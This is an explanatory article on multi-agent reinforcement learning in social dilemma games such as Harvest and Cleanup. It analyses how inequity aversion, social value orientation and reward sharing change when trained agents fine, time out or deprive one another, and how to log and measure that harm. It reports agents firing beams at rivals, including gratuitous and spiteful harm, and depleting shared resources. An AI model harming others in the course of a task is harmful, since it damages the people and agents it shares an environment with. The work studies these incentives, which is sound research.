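# Inequity aversion, social value orientation and reward sharing: how they change harming among multi-agent learners

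## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and kinds of harm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. In the simplest setup, each agent learns only from its own reward. Researchers have also trained agents on a reward that takes into account how the others fare, mostly hoping to get groups of agents to cooperate. This can make agents less harmful to one another, but it can also make harm rewarding where it wasn't before. The result depends on how the reward is changed, on the game, and on the ways the game lets agents harm one another.

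### Several learners in one environment

The usual formal model is the Markov game. At every step, each agent sees part of the environment's state and chooses an action. The actions together determine, with some element of chance, the next state and a separate reward for each agent. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it sees. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, multiplied a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so an apple a hundred steps away was worth a little over a third of an apple at hand. The game reward is the reward that the environment itself gives, which many papers call "extrinsic reward".

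The agents in these experiments learn independently. Each one treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. Leibo and colleagues point out that such agents do not reason about one another's learning. They therefore don't punish in order to improve another agent's later behavior, as a person who fines a cheat may do. Training strengthens an agent's habit of firing only where firing has tended to come before higher reward for that agent.

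### What makes a game a sequential social dilemma

The classic example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get less when both defect than when both cooperate.

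R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S (so mutual cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other), and players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

In a game that runs for a thousand steps, whether an agent cooperates depends on its behavior over many steps, so Leibo and colleagues label policies, rather than single moves, as cooperative or defecting. They take a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, let them play each other, and use the long-run returns in place of the single-move payoffs. If these returns satisfy the social dilemma inequalities from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

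In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition to larger groups by comparing the average rewards of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. They also singled out dilemmas in which defecting is the best choice in the short term but causes damage later. These are hard for agents that learn from experience, because the loss comes long after the act that caused it. Researchers still build test suites around sequential social dilemmas, such as *SocialJax* (2025).

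Researchers must decide which policies count as defecting, and that decision can determine in advance which behaviour is treated as harmful. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game of Leibo and colleagues, each of two players carries a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a time. A hit gives neither player any reward, so competition for apples is the only reason to fire. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce and when a removal lasted longer, and Leibo and colleagues used the rate of firing to measure defection. In Harvest, a later game, an agent that fires at a greedy neighbour may be the one that keeps the apples growing, but it would count as a defector under the Gathering measure.

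### Cleanup, Harvest and HarvestPatch

Most of the evidence on reward transformations and harm comes from three grid-world games. Each game has five agents, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Hughes and colleagues used Cleanup and Harvest. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used Cleanup and HarvestPatch.

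Cleanup has an orchard and, some distance away, a river where waste collects. On each step, more waste appears with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and none grow at the highest level of waste. Each episode starts at that level, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward in itself and works only at close range, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others stay and eat. Each agent does best for itself by leaving the cleaning to others, but if they all do this, none of them earns anything.

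In Harvest, an apple regrows on an empty spot at a rate that depends on how many uneaten apples lie within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more neighbours, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. With none, the spot stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Regrowth therefore takes about 20 steps on average beside three apples and 200 beside one. A group can keep eating if it always leaves a few apples in each cluster, but each agent gains immediately by taking the apple in front of it.

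For HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues rearranged the apples into separate patches, spaced so that apples help each other regrow only within the same patch. A patch therefore survives as long as it has one apple, but it is permanently lost if an agent eats that last one, which they call an "endangered apple". Depleting the apples was a matter of degree in Harvest, but here it is close to a yes-or-no act, because an observer can identify the step at which an agent destroyed a patch.

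### The fining beam

In all three games, every agent also has a beam that it can use to fine another agent. A hit takes 1 unit of reward, the value of one apple, from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it strikes, so the group loses 51. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a miss takes nothing from the shooter, so a record of shots fired may include many that reduced no agent's reward.

The beam worked differently in the earlier commons game from which Harvest descends. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents could use it to remove one another from play for 25 steps. The hit itself changed neither agent's reward, but the target lost the apples it could have eaten in that time, and the shooter lost a little time chasing and aiming. Experiments with human participants had let people pay a fee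 to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues thought the time-out was more realistic because it acts inside the game instead of only changing the scores. Hughes and colleagues later went back to fines.

What an agent can gain by firing depends on the type of beam. In the experiments of Perolat and colleagues, agents first learned not to fire because they found no benefit in it. They then became so good at collecting apples that they depleted the supply. When apples were scarce, they learned that removing a rival with the beam left more for themselves, and they later began firing when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered even as fighting increased, because fewer agents were eating at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. Harvesting was much less sustainable with the beam switched off. When only one of twelve agents could use the beam, that agent took over a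 territory and collected more apples than the others.

A time-out thus benefits the shooter almost automatically, because it removes the rival and leaves its apples for the shooter to eat. A fined rival stays where it was and can eat the next apple, so the shooter gets more apples only if the rival behaves differently afterwards, either by moving away at once or by learning over many episodes to keep its distance. Evidence that agents fire time-out beams to get more apples is therefore weak evidence that they would fire fining beams for the same reason.

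### Acting on a changed version of the payoffs

The idea of altering rewards has a precedent in social psychology. The 1978 version of Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory starts from each person's self-interested payoffs in a situation, which they called the given matrix. People then transform these payoffs by taking wider considerations into account, and act on the result, the effective matrix. Whitehouse and Van Vugt (2003), in *Genuine Giving or Selfish Sacrifice?*, give the example of Peter, whose friends invite him to watch football at the pub on his partner Jane's birthday. His given preferences favour going to the pub. After the transformation he may stay with Jane, and this looks the same whether he does it because he wants her to be happy, because he fears the repercussions, or because she once made a similar sacrifice for him.

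Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*, list the forms that the transformation can take. A person may try to raise the joint outcome, make outcomes more equal, raise the other's outcome, widen a lead over the other, or lower the other's outcome. The last two give a person reason to harm the other. Seeking equality can also do so, though less obviously, because a gap also closes when the person ahead loses.

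McKee and colleagues applied this scheme to learning agents. The given matrix corresponds to the game reward, and the effective matrix to the transformed reward, on which the designer trains the agent. Psychologists have to infer a person's transformation from behaviour, whereas the designer of a learning agent specifies it directly. The experiments use three families of transformations.

- Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for unequal earnings. Advantageous inequity aversion penalises having more than others, and people often call it guilt; disadvantageous inequity aversion, often called envy, penalises having less. Hughes and colleagues adapted both from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.
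- Social value orientation sets a target for how reward should fall between the agent and the rest of the group, and penalises any departure from it. An angle expresses the target: 0° is selfish, 45° prosocial, 90° altruistic, and anything below 0° competitive.
- Reward mixing, or reward sharing, trains the agent on a weighted sum of its own game reward and the game rewards of others.

The weight on others' reward matters most for harm. It is the amount by which an agent's transformed reward rises or falls when another agent's game reward rises by one. An agent that hurts another loses transformed reward if the weight is positive, in addition to the penalty for the shot, and gains from the other's loss if the weight is negative. In reward mixing, the designer sets the weight directly and it stays fixed. Under inequity aversion and social value orientation, it can change sign during an episode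 as one agent's earnings overtake another's, and the exact point can be calculated from the formulas.

### Kinds of harm

Harm is any action that lowers another agent's game reward. This definition is broad enough to include eating an apple that a neighbour was about to reach, so harm needs to be divided into narrower kinds before the term is of much use.

Instrumental harm brings the harming agent more game reward, now or later. In Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple of a cluster earns 1 and deprives the others of every apple that would have regrown there. Firing the beam can also increase the shooter's reward. If a fined neighbour stays away for a while and the shooter eats three apples that the neighbour would have eaten, the shooter gains 2 after subtracting the 1 it lost by firing.

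Gratuitous harm never brings any game reward. Suppose one agent fines another on a bare stretch of the map, and the second agent walks on as before. The first agent loses 1 reward and the second loses 50, but the fine doesn't change how many apples anyone eats.

Punishment is harm that depends on what its target has done. An agent in Harvest punishes if it fires at neighbours that have just emptied a cluster but not at those that leave the last apple. Punishment is also either instrumental or gratuitous harm, depending on whether the punisher benefits. It is instrumental if the neighbours learn to spare the last apples and the punisher collects more as a result, and gratuitous if they learn nothing or only others benefit.

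A spiteful agent values another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a Center on Long-Term Risk report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite in nearly these terms and counts vengefulness as one variety, distinct from punishing for the sake of results. For example, an agent in Harvest might seek out and fine the neighbour that emptied the last cluster, even though every apple has gone and none can grow back. The agent has nothing left to win or protect in that episode, and it loses 1 unit of reward for every hit. An agent that valued the neighbour's loss would behave this way, but an agent without such values might also do so for a time if it had learned to fire while there were still apples to fight over.

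These definitions use different criteria, so a single shot can meet several of them. Suppose agent A fines agent B just after B eats the last apple in a cluster. A may have learned to fire at anything between it and food, in which case it is a coincidence that B had just emptied the cluster. A may have learned to fire at agents that empty clusters. Or A's reward may include a penalty for earning less than others, and B's latest apple has just put B ahead. An agent with this penalty would fire just as readily at a neighbour that got ahead by harvesting carefully. But it will often hit over-eaters, because they tend to be ahead, and an observer could easily conclude that it was protecting the shared apples.

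An agent may also fire without any motive. Early in training, McKee and colleagues' selfish agents fired so often while trying out actions that their total rewards were negative, but they quickly learned to stop. A count of hits from those early episodes would make this exploration look like a feud.

A count of shots therefore measures how much agents fine each other, but not why. Van Lange and colleagues make the same point about people, since observers can see two people react to each other but can't directly see their motives. Researchers who study trained agents have an advantage. Ordinary play mixes different cases together, but they can rerun the same situation with one thing changed, such as a B that is ahead but left the last apple alone, or a map with nothing left to protect.

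## Measuring harm before the reward is changed

To credit a transformation with reducing harm, a designer has to know how much harm the same agents did when they trained on game reward alone. Some harm disappears without any transformation, because selfish agents learn that harming others doesn't increase their own reward. A fair comparison needs a detailed log of who harmed whom and a group of selfish agents trained in the same game with the same beam.

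### What to log

Because misses are free in Hughes and colleagues' games, training does little to discourage them, and agents that hardly ever hit each other may go on firing into empty space. A useful log therefore records more than the number of shots. It has an entry for each one, with:

- the step, the shooter, and the agent it hit, if any;
- the game reward that the target lost, and the game reward that the shooter paid;
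- what the target had done in the steps before, such as eating the last apple of a cluster, cleaning the river or firing at the shooter;
- the smoothed reward of both agents at that moment, meaning a running sum of each agent's game rewards in which older rewards count for less.

The log should include smoothed reward because it helps to distinguish firing at over-eaters from firing at whoever is ahead. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, already supplies part of this log by reporting each hit and its target. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses those events to label hits in a four-player harvesting game.

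A target loses 50 reward each time a fining beam hits it, but a time-out beam makes it lose the apples it would have eaten, which no log records. A researcher can estimate this loss by restoring the game to the step before the shot, then continuing it both with the shot and with the shooter standing still instead. Each version needs several runs because apples regrow partly by chance. The same runs show whether the shooter gained game reward within the episode, but not whether it gains any later, once the target has learned to keep away.

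Shot counts also need to be converted to rates. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of shots in Gathering by the time both agents were in play, since an agent has nobody to fire at while its rival is out. For example, 20 shots in 1,000 steps is 2 per hundred steps, but if both agents were in play for only 250 of those steps, the rate is 8 per hundred.

Random exploration makes agents fire even late in training. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the share of actions chosen at random fell from 100% to 10%. Random actions were spread evenly over eight options, one of which was firing the beam, so at 10% an agent that never chose to fire would still fire on 1.25% of steps. Researchers should mark the random shots in the log or switch exploration off while they measure harm.

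Logging what each target had just done lets researchers compare how often an agent fires at different kinds of neighbour. Suppose an agent meets greedy neighbours, which have just emptied a cluster, 200 times and fires 30 times. It meets careful neighbours, which left the last apple, 800 times and fires 40 times. It fires at careful neighbours more often in total, but at only 5% of those it meets, compared with 15% of the greedy ones. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison cleaner by pairing their agent with partners that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random, and tracking how often it punished each.

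Retaliation needs a separate measure, because an agent may fire at whoever fired at it, regardless of what anyone did to the apples. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a simple one, although its players were language models in a ten-round contribution game. It correlates the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment that player gave in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every model size, so there was little sign of retaliation. Players that contributed more received more punishment, except from a model with 32 billion parameters, which punished low contributors. Total punishment alone would not have shown that difference. In a grid-world game, blocks of, say, 50 steps could serve as rounds.

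Agents can also harm others by destroying apple patches, which a log of beam shots would miss. For HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues built a score called abstention from how many endangered apples an agent ate and when it ate them. An agent scores 1 if it eats none, or eats them only on the final step, when the patch has no time left to regrow. It would score 0 if it finished off every patch on the first step. The timing matters because destroying a patch early deprives the others of many more apples.

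### The peace metric

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group of agents with mixed incentives, and introduced four. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, equality is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), and sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

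peace = (N × T − K) / T

Here N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in the episode, and K is the total number of steps agents spent in time-out. With twelve agents and a thousand steps, peace is 12 if nobody hits anyone. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025 unless the episode ends before the agent returns. A value of 10 means 80 removals. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) measures peace as the proportion of time steps in which agents are not in time-out, so an episode with a peace of 10 would score about 83%.

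Peace has an advantage over a count of shots because it ignores misses. But it measures lost time, which is only sometimes harmful. An agent that spends 25 steps in time-out while the map is bare loses no apples, yet peace falls by as much as it would in the middle of a harvest. Exploration also lowers peace. Perolat and colleagues' agents ended training with the same 10% rate of random actions, chosen from eight options, so twelve agents would fire up to 150 random shots per episode, and some of those would hit.

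The peace measure doesn't count fines, because a fined agent stays in play. When Hughes and colleagues switched to the fining beam, they dropped peace, kept the other three measures, and reused the letter P for the amount of waste that agents cleaned from the river.

Fines also distort the equality measure, because it divides by the group's total reward. If one of two agents ends with 50 and the other with −49, the formula gives an equality of −48.5, though the measure is meant to run from 0 to 1. The lowest return in the group is easier to interpret. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, report it alongside collective return because their most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing.

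### Collective return can rise along with harm

Take three groups of five agents in a game with the 1-and-50 fining beam, where apples are the only source of positive reward.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten | 300 | 600 | 396 |
| Hits | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward lost by targets | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Reward paid by shooters | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Collective return | 300 | 396 | 396 |

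If a change in training turned group A into group B, collective return would rise by 96, or almost a third, but the reward destroyed by fines would rise from 0 to 204. Group C reaches the same return as group B without any fines. If all four hits in group B struck the same agent, that agent lost 200 and probably ended the episode with a return far below zero.

The table also shows how to estimate fines from published results that include no log. If misses are free and nothing else affects reward, the number of hits is apples eaten minus collective return, all divided by 51. For group B that is (600 − 396) / 51 = 4. Hughes and colleagues compared the same two quantities to show how much reward their agents lost to fines in Harvest.

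With a time-out beam, hits take nothing directly from the return, so even this estimate is impossible. In Perolat and colleagues' training run, peace rose for roughly the first 900 episodes, until the harvest collapsed. At the low point, agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, peace fell steadily while efficiency climbed back to slightly above its original level. Anyone watching only the return would have called this last phase a recovery and missed the growing conflict. Peace alone would have been equally misleading, because it rose before the collapse, while agents were learning to strip the map faster.

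### What selfish agents learn to do

A fine takes 50 units from its target, but a selfish shooter's reward does not include that loss. The shooter learns from the 1 unit it loses by firing, the time it spends aiming, and anything it gains afterwards. Where firing lowers the shooter's reward and brings no later gain, training should therefore remove it, however much it damages the target. Most of the harm that remains among selfish agents should then be instrumental.

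Leibo and colleagues' results in Gathering fit this prediction. They trained two agents for 40 million steps, using a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action, and varied how fast apples returned and how long a removed agent stayed out. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and removals were longer, as one would expect if they fire to win apples. The effect of patience is stronger evidence. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, which makes sense if the benefit of a hit comes afterwards, when the shooter can eat without competition. But when apples returned so quickly that one agent couldn't eat them all, even the patient agents did not learn to fire. If agents harmed each other for no gain, there would be no obvious reason for their firing to depend so closely on the supply of apples.

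Larger networks also made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because aggression is harder to learn, since an agent has to aim at a moving rival but can collect apples almost without regard to the other agent. An agent with a small network may therefore fire rarely because it lacks skill. Designers who compare a transformed agent with a selfish one should give both the same network and the same amount of training.

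Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents benefited from tagging by comparing the average returns of agents that could tag with those of agents that couldn't, in groups with different numbers of each. Late in training, taggers had higher returns in every mix, so any agent would do better as a tagger. The group's total harvest was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, but self-interest pushed the group towards twelve taggers.

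These returns show that a policy of tagging increased an agent's reward on average, but not whether each hit did. Some of the hits that agents made when apples were more plentiful may still have protected a future harvest, while others may have been gratuitous, carried over from situations in which tagging did increase reward. A hit with a time-out beam takes the shooter only a little time, so training puts little pressure on agents to stop making useless hits.

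The fining beam is a stricter test because the shooter loses an apple's worth of reward with every hit. Five untrained agents that choose evenly among eight actions fire it about 625 times in a thousand-step episode, and if one shot in twenty hits, the group loses about 1,600 in reward. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents soon stopped fining one another, but they did not learn to cooperate. Their groups ended with an average collective return of 588 in HarvestPatch, where they could not reliably avoid using up the apples, and −9.9 in Cleanup, where too few agents cleaned the river.

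Eating apples can't make a return negative, so the Cleanup groups must have lost slightly more reward to the beam than they gained from apples. A little fining is enough to do this. If they ate nothing, one hit every five episodes would produce the average, and so would ten missed shots per episode if each miss subtracts 1 in this version. Fining had become rare, but agents still harmed each other by eating the last apples and leaving the river dirty, both of which benefit the agent responsible.

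McKee and colleagues' setup also made it hard for an agent to benefit from punishing others. They drew five agents at random from a population of thirty for each episode, so an agent that fined another had about a one-in-seven chance of meeting it in its next episode. If the fine taught the target to behave better, other agents would receive most of the benefit. Agents that always play in the same group of five have more to gain from deterring each other, so the disappearance of fines in a large population is weaker evidence that fines would disappear in such a group.

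Hughes and colleagues tested more directly whether agents harm others for no gain, using a two-player game called Take apples. Each player has its own room, and the player with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the uneaten apples from the other's room. Pressing the button gains the player nothing. Their selfish agents did not press it.

Recent work has found the same split between harm that earns the agent reward and harm that doesn't. Tang and colleagues gave an extra action for punishing others to several kinds of learning agents, including some that learned independently from their own rewards. In one of their games, an agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. If half the coins the agents take are the wrong colour, the group's total averages zero. The independent learners kept taking each other's coins and did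 not learn to punish effectively. In another game, a few agents could pick forbidden berries worth 4 instead of ordinary ones worth 3, but doing so permanently cut the value of the ordinary berries to 1. The independent learners with access to the forbidden berries kept picking them, and the others never learned to stop them.

Punishing in these games took as much reward from the punisher as from the target, so we can infer little from the result about a beam that takes 50 from its target and 1 from its user. Tang and colleagues also included a method that gives agents a bonus for punishing in line with a group norm. With this bonus, both agents in the coin game ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins, even though punishing brought no gain in game reward.

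Selfish agents are a fair baseline only if their game has the same incentives to harm as the game played by the agents they are compared with, and games with the same name can differ in this. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the penalty beam takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from the target, and can also remove the target for 25 steps. The chance to remove another agent gives a selfish agent an added incentive to fire. If an agent with a changed reward fired more or less in this version than a selfish agent did in the original Cleanup, the beam could account for part of the difference.

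Agents labelled "selfish" may also be trained on more than game reward. McKee and colleagues' agents at 0° have this label, but unless the designer sets the strength of the social term to zero, the formula still lowers an agent's reward when the others earn. That gives the agent a slight incentive to reduce their earnings. Those groups stopped fining despite this incentive, which makes the result more striking, but a designer who wants to know what game reward alone produces should train the baseline with the social term switched off.

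## Calculating when a transformed reward makes harming pay

Before training any agents, a designer can work out which harms a reward formula favours from two numbers, the weight on others' reward and the weight on an agent's own reward. The second weight is how much the agent's transformed reward rises when its own game reward rises by one. A selfish agent has a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on everyone else's.

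Call the weight on own reward p and the weight on another agent's reward q. If the agent gives up c to make the other lose m, its transformed reward changes by −pc − qm. As long as p is positive, this is a gain only when q is negative and

c/m < −q/p

For the fining beam, c/m is 1/50, or 0.02, so a hit pays whenever −q/p is above 0.02.

Other harms bring the agent a gain g, as when it eats the last apple of a cluster. Its transformed reward then changes by pg − qm. If q is zero or negative, the harm increases that reward no matter how much the other agent loses. If q is positive, it does so only when m < gp/q.

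The thresholds and worked examples below are original calculations from the published formulas, except where a paper is credited. They show which actions earn the most transformed reward. Whether agents learn those actions also depends on exploration, since an agent that never hits anyone cannot learn that hitting increases its reward.

### Reward mixing

In the simplest version of reward mixing, each of two agents hands over a share s of its game reward and receives the same share of the other's:

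transformed reward = (1 − s) × own reward + s × other's reward

The weight on the other agent's reward, s, is positive, so harm that lowers the agent's own reward always lowers its transformed reward too. At s = 0.1, a hit with the fining beam changes the shooter's transformed reward by −0.9 − 5 = −5.9, compared with −1 for a selfish agent.

A harmful action that brings the agent a gain can still increase its transformed reward. The agent will take a gain g that causes the other a loss m if m < g(1 − s)/s. At s = 0.25 this limit is 3g, so in Harvest the agent would eat the last apple of a cluster if this deprived the other of fewer than three apples. At s = 0.5 it would do so only if the other lost less than one apple.

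The same rule gives the amount of sharing needed to remove the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. A mixing agent has no reason to defect once (1 − s)/s is 3 or less, which means giving away at least a quarter. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) reports the same threshold for its two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can keep up to 3/4 of their own rewards. That paper uses s for the share an agent keeps, whereas s here is the share it gives away.

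With more agents, each recipient gets a smaller part of what an agent gives away. If each of five agents gives away a total share s of its reward, divided equally among the other four, it puts a weight of s/4 on each of them. At s = 0.5, an agent will take one apple as long as the other four together lose fewer than four apples. To make every agent's apples count equally, each has to give away 0.8 and keep 0.2. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) states that when each of n agents keeps 1/n, they all train on the same team reward. Cooperation is then preferable by definition, so agents never have to keep less than 1/n to resolve the dilemma, and in many games they can keep more.

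Agents do not have to share rewards equally. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* represents the general case as a matrix that multiplies the list of game rewards. The entry in row i and column j is agent i's weight on agent j's reward, so a designer can read the sign of every weight from the matrix. Choosing who receives each transfer can also let agents keep more of their own reward. In one three-player game, players could keep 3/5 of their own reward when they shared equally, but 3/4 when the recipients were better chosen.

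### Linear social value orientation

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a formula for SVO that also has fixed weights:

transformed reward = own reward × cos θ + others' mean reward × sin θ

With two agents, the weight on own reward is cos θ and the weight on the other's is sin θ. At 0° the agent is exactly selfish. At 45° the two weights are equal, and the agent behaves like a mixing agent with s = 0.5. Below 0° the weight on the other's reward is negative, and harming the other at a loss to itself raises the agent's transformed reward if the ratio of its own loss to the other's, c/m, is below the tangent of the angle's absolute value. At −15°, which Madhushani and colleagues call competitive, the threshold is tan 15°, or 0.27, so the agent will give up 1 whenever the other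 loses more than about 3.7, regardless of who is ahead or what the other has done.

In a group of n, a loss to one agent lowers the others' mean by only 1/(n − 1) of that loss, so the threshold shrinks by the same factor. For five agents at −15° it is 0.067, still above the beam's 0.02. A hit subtracts 1 × cos 15° = 0.97 from the shooter's transformed reward, but it also lowers the others' mean by 12.5, which adds 12.5 × sin 15° = 3.24. The shooter therefore gains about 2.3. At +45° it would lose about 9.5 from the same hit. The break-even point for five agents is −4.6°, so even a slightly competitive agent gains from every hit it lands throughout the episode.

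Madhushani and colleagues' five-player mushroom game offers a similar choice without a fining beam. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom on the map with probability 0.25. Eating a red mushroom gives a reward of 1. At −15°, eating an orange mushroom raises an agent's transformed reward if the others lose more than about 1.5 in total on average, which requires about six red mushrooms that they would otherwise have eaten. This calculation leaves out the 15 steps for which the eater is frozen and any red mushrooms it would have eaten itself. Agents with low or negative angles did eat some orange mushrooms.

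Averaging also weakens the concern for others that a positive angle produces. A 45° agent in a group of five gives its own reward the same weight as the mean reward of the other four, so it will take an apple even if the others lose up to four in total as a result. To weight every agent's apples equally, it would need an angle of about 76°, whose tangent is 4. An agent labelled "prosocial" at 45° is therefore much less considerate in a group of five than in a pair.

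Mohamed and colleagues use a third variant, which adds the SVO term to the agent's full game reward instead of replacing that reward, so the agent's own reward counts twice. With two agents and a social term of strength 1, this lowers the threshold at −15° from 0.27 to 0.13 in a single step.

### Inequity aversion

Under inequity aversion, the weight on another's reward depends on who is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the formula to explain why people in some experiments split money fairly and pay to punish free riders, yet behave selfishly in others. For two people with payoffs x (own) and y (other's), it is

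utility = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The first penalty applies when the person is behind and the second when the person is ahead. Only one can apply at a time, so the formula splits into two simpler ones:

- behind: (1 + α)x − αy
- ahead: (1 − β)x + βy

These have the same form as reward mixing. A person who is ahead acts like a mixer who gives away a share β, and a person who is behind acts like one whose share is −α. For someone behind, costly harm pays if

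c/m < α/(1 + α)

provided that the harm doesn't put the other behind. Fehr and Schmidt give the example of α = 4, at which a person will give up one dollar to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25 dollars. The threshold is always below 1, because an act that costs more than it inflicts would widen the gap.

An α of about 0.02 is enough for someone to give up 1 unit of reward to take 50 with the fining beam from a person who would still be ahead afterwards. To fit the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The last three values give thresholds of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.8, so on these assumptions seven people in ten would use the beam in this case.

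A person who is ahead puts a positive weight on the other's reward, so harming the other at a loss to themselves never increases their transformed reward. Taking from the other still can, if m < g(1 − β)/β, where g is the taker's gain and m is the other's loss. At β = 0.6, the highest value that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a person who is ahead takes a dollar only if the other loses less than 67 cents. At β = 0.05, the limit is $19.

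Fehr and Schmidt required β to be at least 0 and below 1. At 1, someone ahead would throw money away just to reduce the lead, which they thought implausible. A negative β means enjoying being ahead. They believed that some people are like this, but left negative values out because they made almost no difference in the games they studied. They calculated that, in a group of four where each unit of punishment costs half a unit, such a person would punish a cooperator only if β were −3 or lower. That reason for leaving out negative values does not carry over to the fining beam, because with a cost of 0.02 and a group of five, their formula puts the threshold at only −0.08.

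In a group of n, each comparison is divided by n − 1. If k of the others are ahead of the agent and l are behind, it pays to harm one that stays ahead when

c/m < α / (n − 1 + αk − βl)

Fehr and Schmidt derived a condition of this form for people who punish free riders in a public-goods game. In their model, one sufficiently envious person can make the threat of punishment credible and so lead selfish players to contribute. In a group of five, if punishing took as little from the punisher as the fining beam does, that person would need an α of only about 0.09 and enough aversion to being ahead to contribute willingly. The negative weight that makes harm attractive can therefore also support cooperation. But this result assumes that players foresee the punishment, and Fehr and Schmidt say their model does not explain how play changes over time.

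The formula also depends only on payoffs, so an agent with a fixed α responds to an unequal split the same way however it was chosen. In one bargaining experiment they discuss, however, people rejected more of the unequal offers when another person had chosen the split than when a random device had.

### Smoothed rewards

Fehr and Schmidt compared final payoffs, but learning agents are paid throughout an episode and seldom at the same moment. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, comparing rewards step by step would make each look ahead of the other once, though they have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards:

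smoothed reward now = d × smoothed reward one step ago + game reward now

The decay factor d is the learner's discount factor multiplied by a number the designer chooses. If d is 0.9, the first agent's apple still counts for 0.81 at step 12, so the gap is only 0.19. The transformed reward at each step is the game reward minus the two penalties, which are calculated from smoothed rewards. Every agent also observes everyone's smoothed reward, so it can learn to act differently when it is behind. In the main formula, α is the penalty for being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt, but the paper's supplementary theory swaps α and β.

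Smoothing makes the penalties much stronger without changing the signs. An apple enters the game reward once, but it stays in the smoothed reward and affects the penalty at every later step. With d = 0.9, it counts for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 in total, before any discounting of later rewards. So α and β act as if they were ten times as large, as long as the order of the agents stays the same. With two agents, an α of 5 acts like 50, and the threshold for costly harm rises from 0.83 to 0.98.

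Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Over time, at d = 0.95, even this small β adds up to 1, the value that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. An agent that stays ahead of everyone would then gain nothing from eating, and with slower decay it would lose by eating. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether in Cleanup.

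A smoothed reward also counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river appears to be behind even if apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to its smoothed reward. This can change which agent counts as ahead, so harming that would have raised an agent's transformed reward can lower it instead.

### One shot with the fining beam

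Suppose two agents, A and B, have smoothed rewards of 2 and 6. Both have α = 5 and β = 0.05. Neither is about to eat, and decay can be ignored for a single step.

If A does not fire, it is 4 behind and its transformed reward is −5 × 4 = −20. If it fires and hits, A loses 1 and B loses 50, which leaves them at 1 and −44. A is then 45 ahead, and its transformed reward is −1 − 0.05 × 45 = −3.25. Firing therefore improves A's transformed reward by 16.75, although A gains no apple and the pair is 51 worse off.

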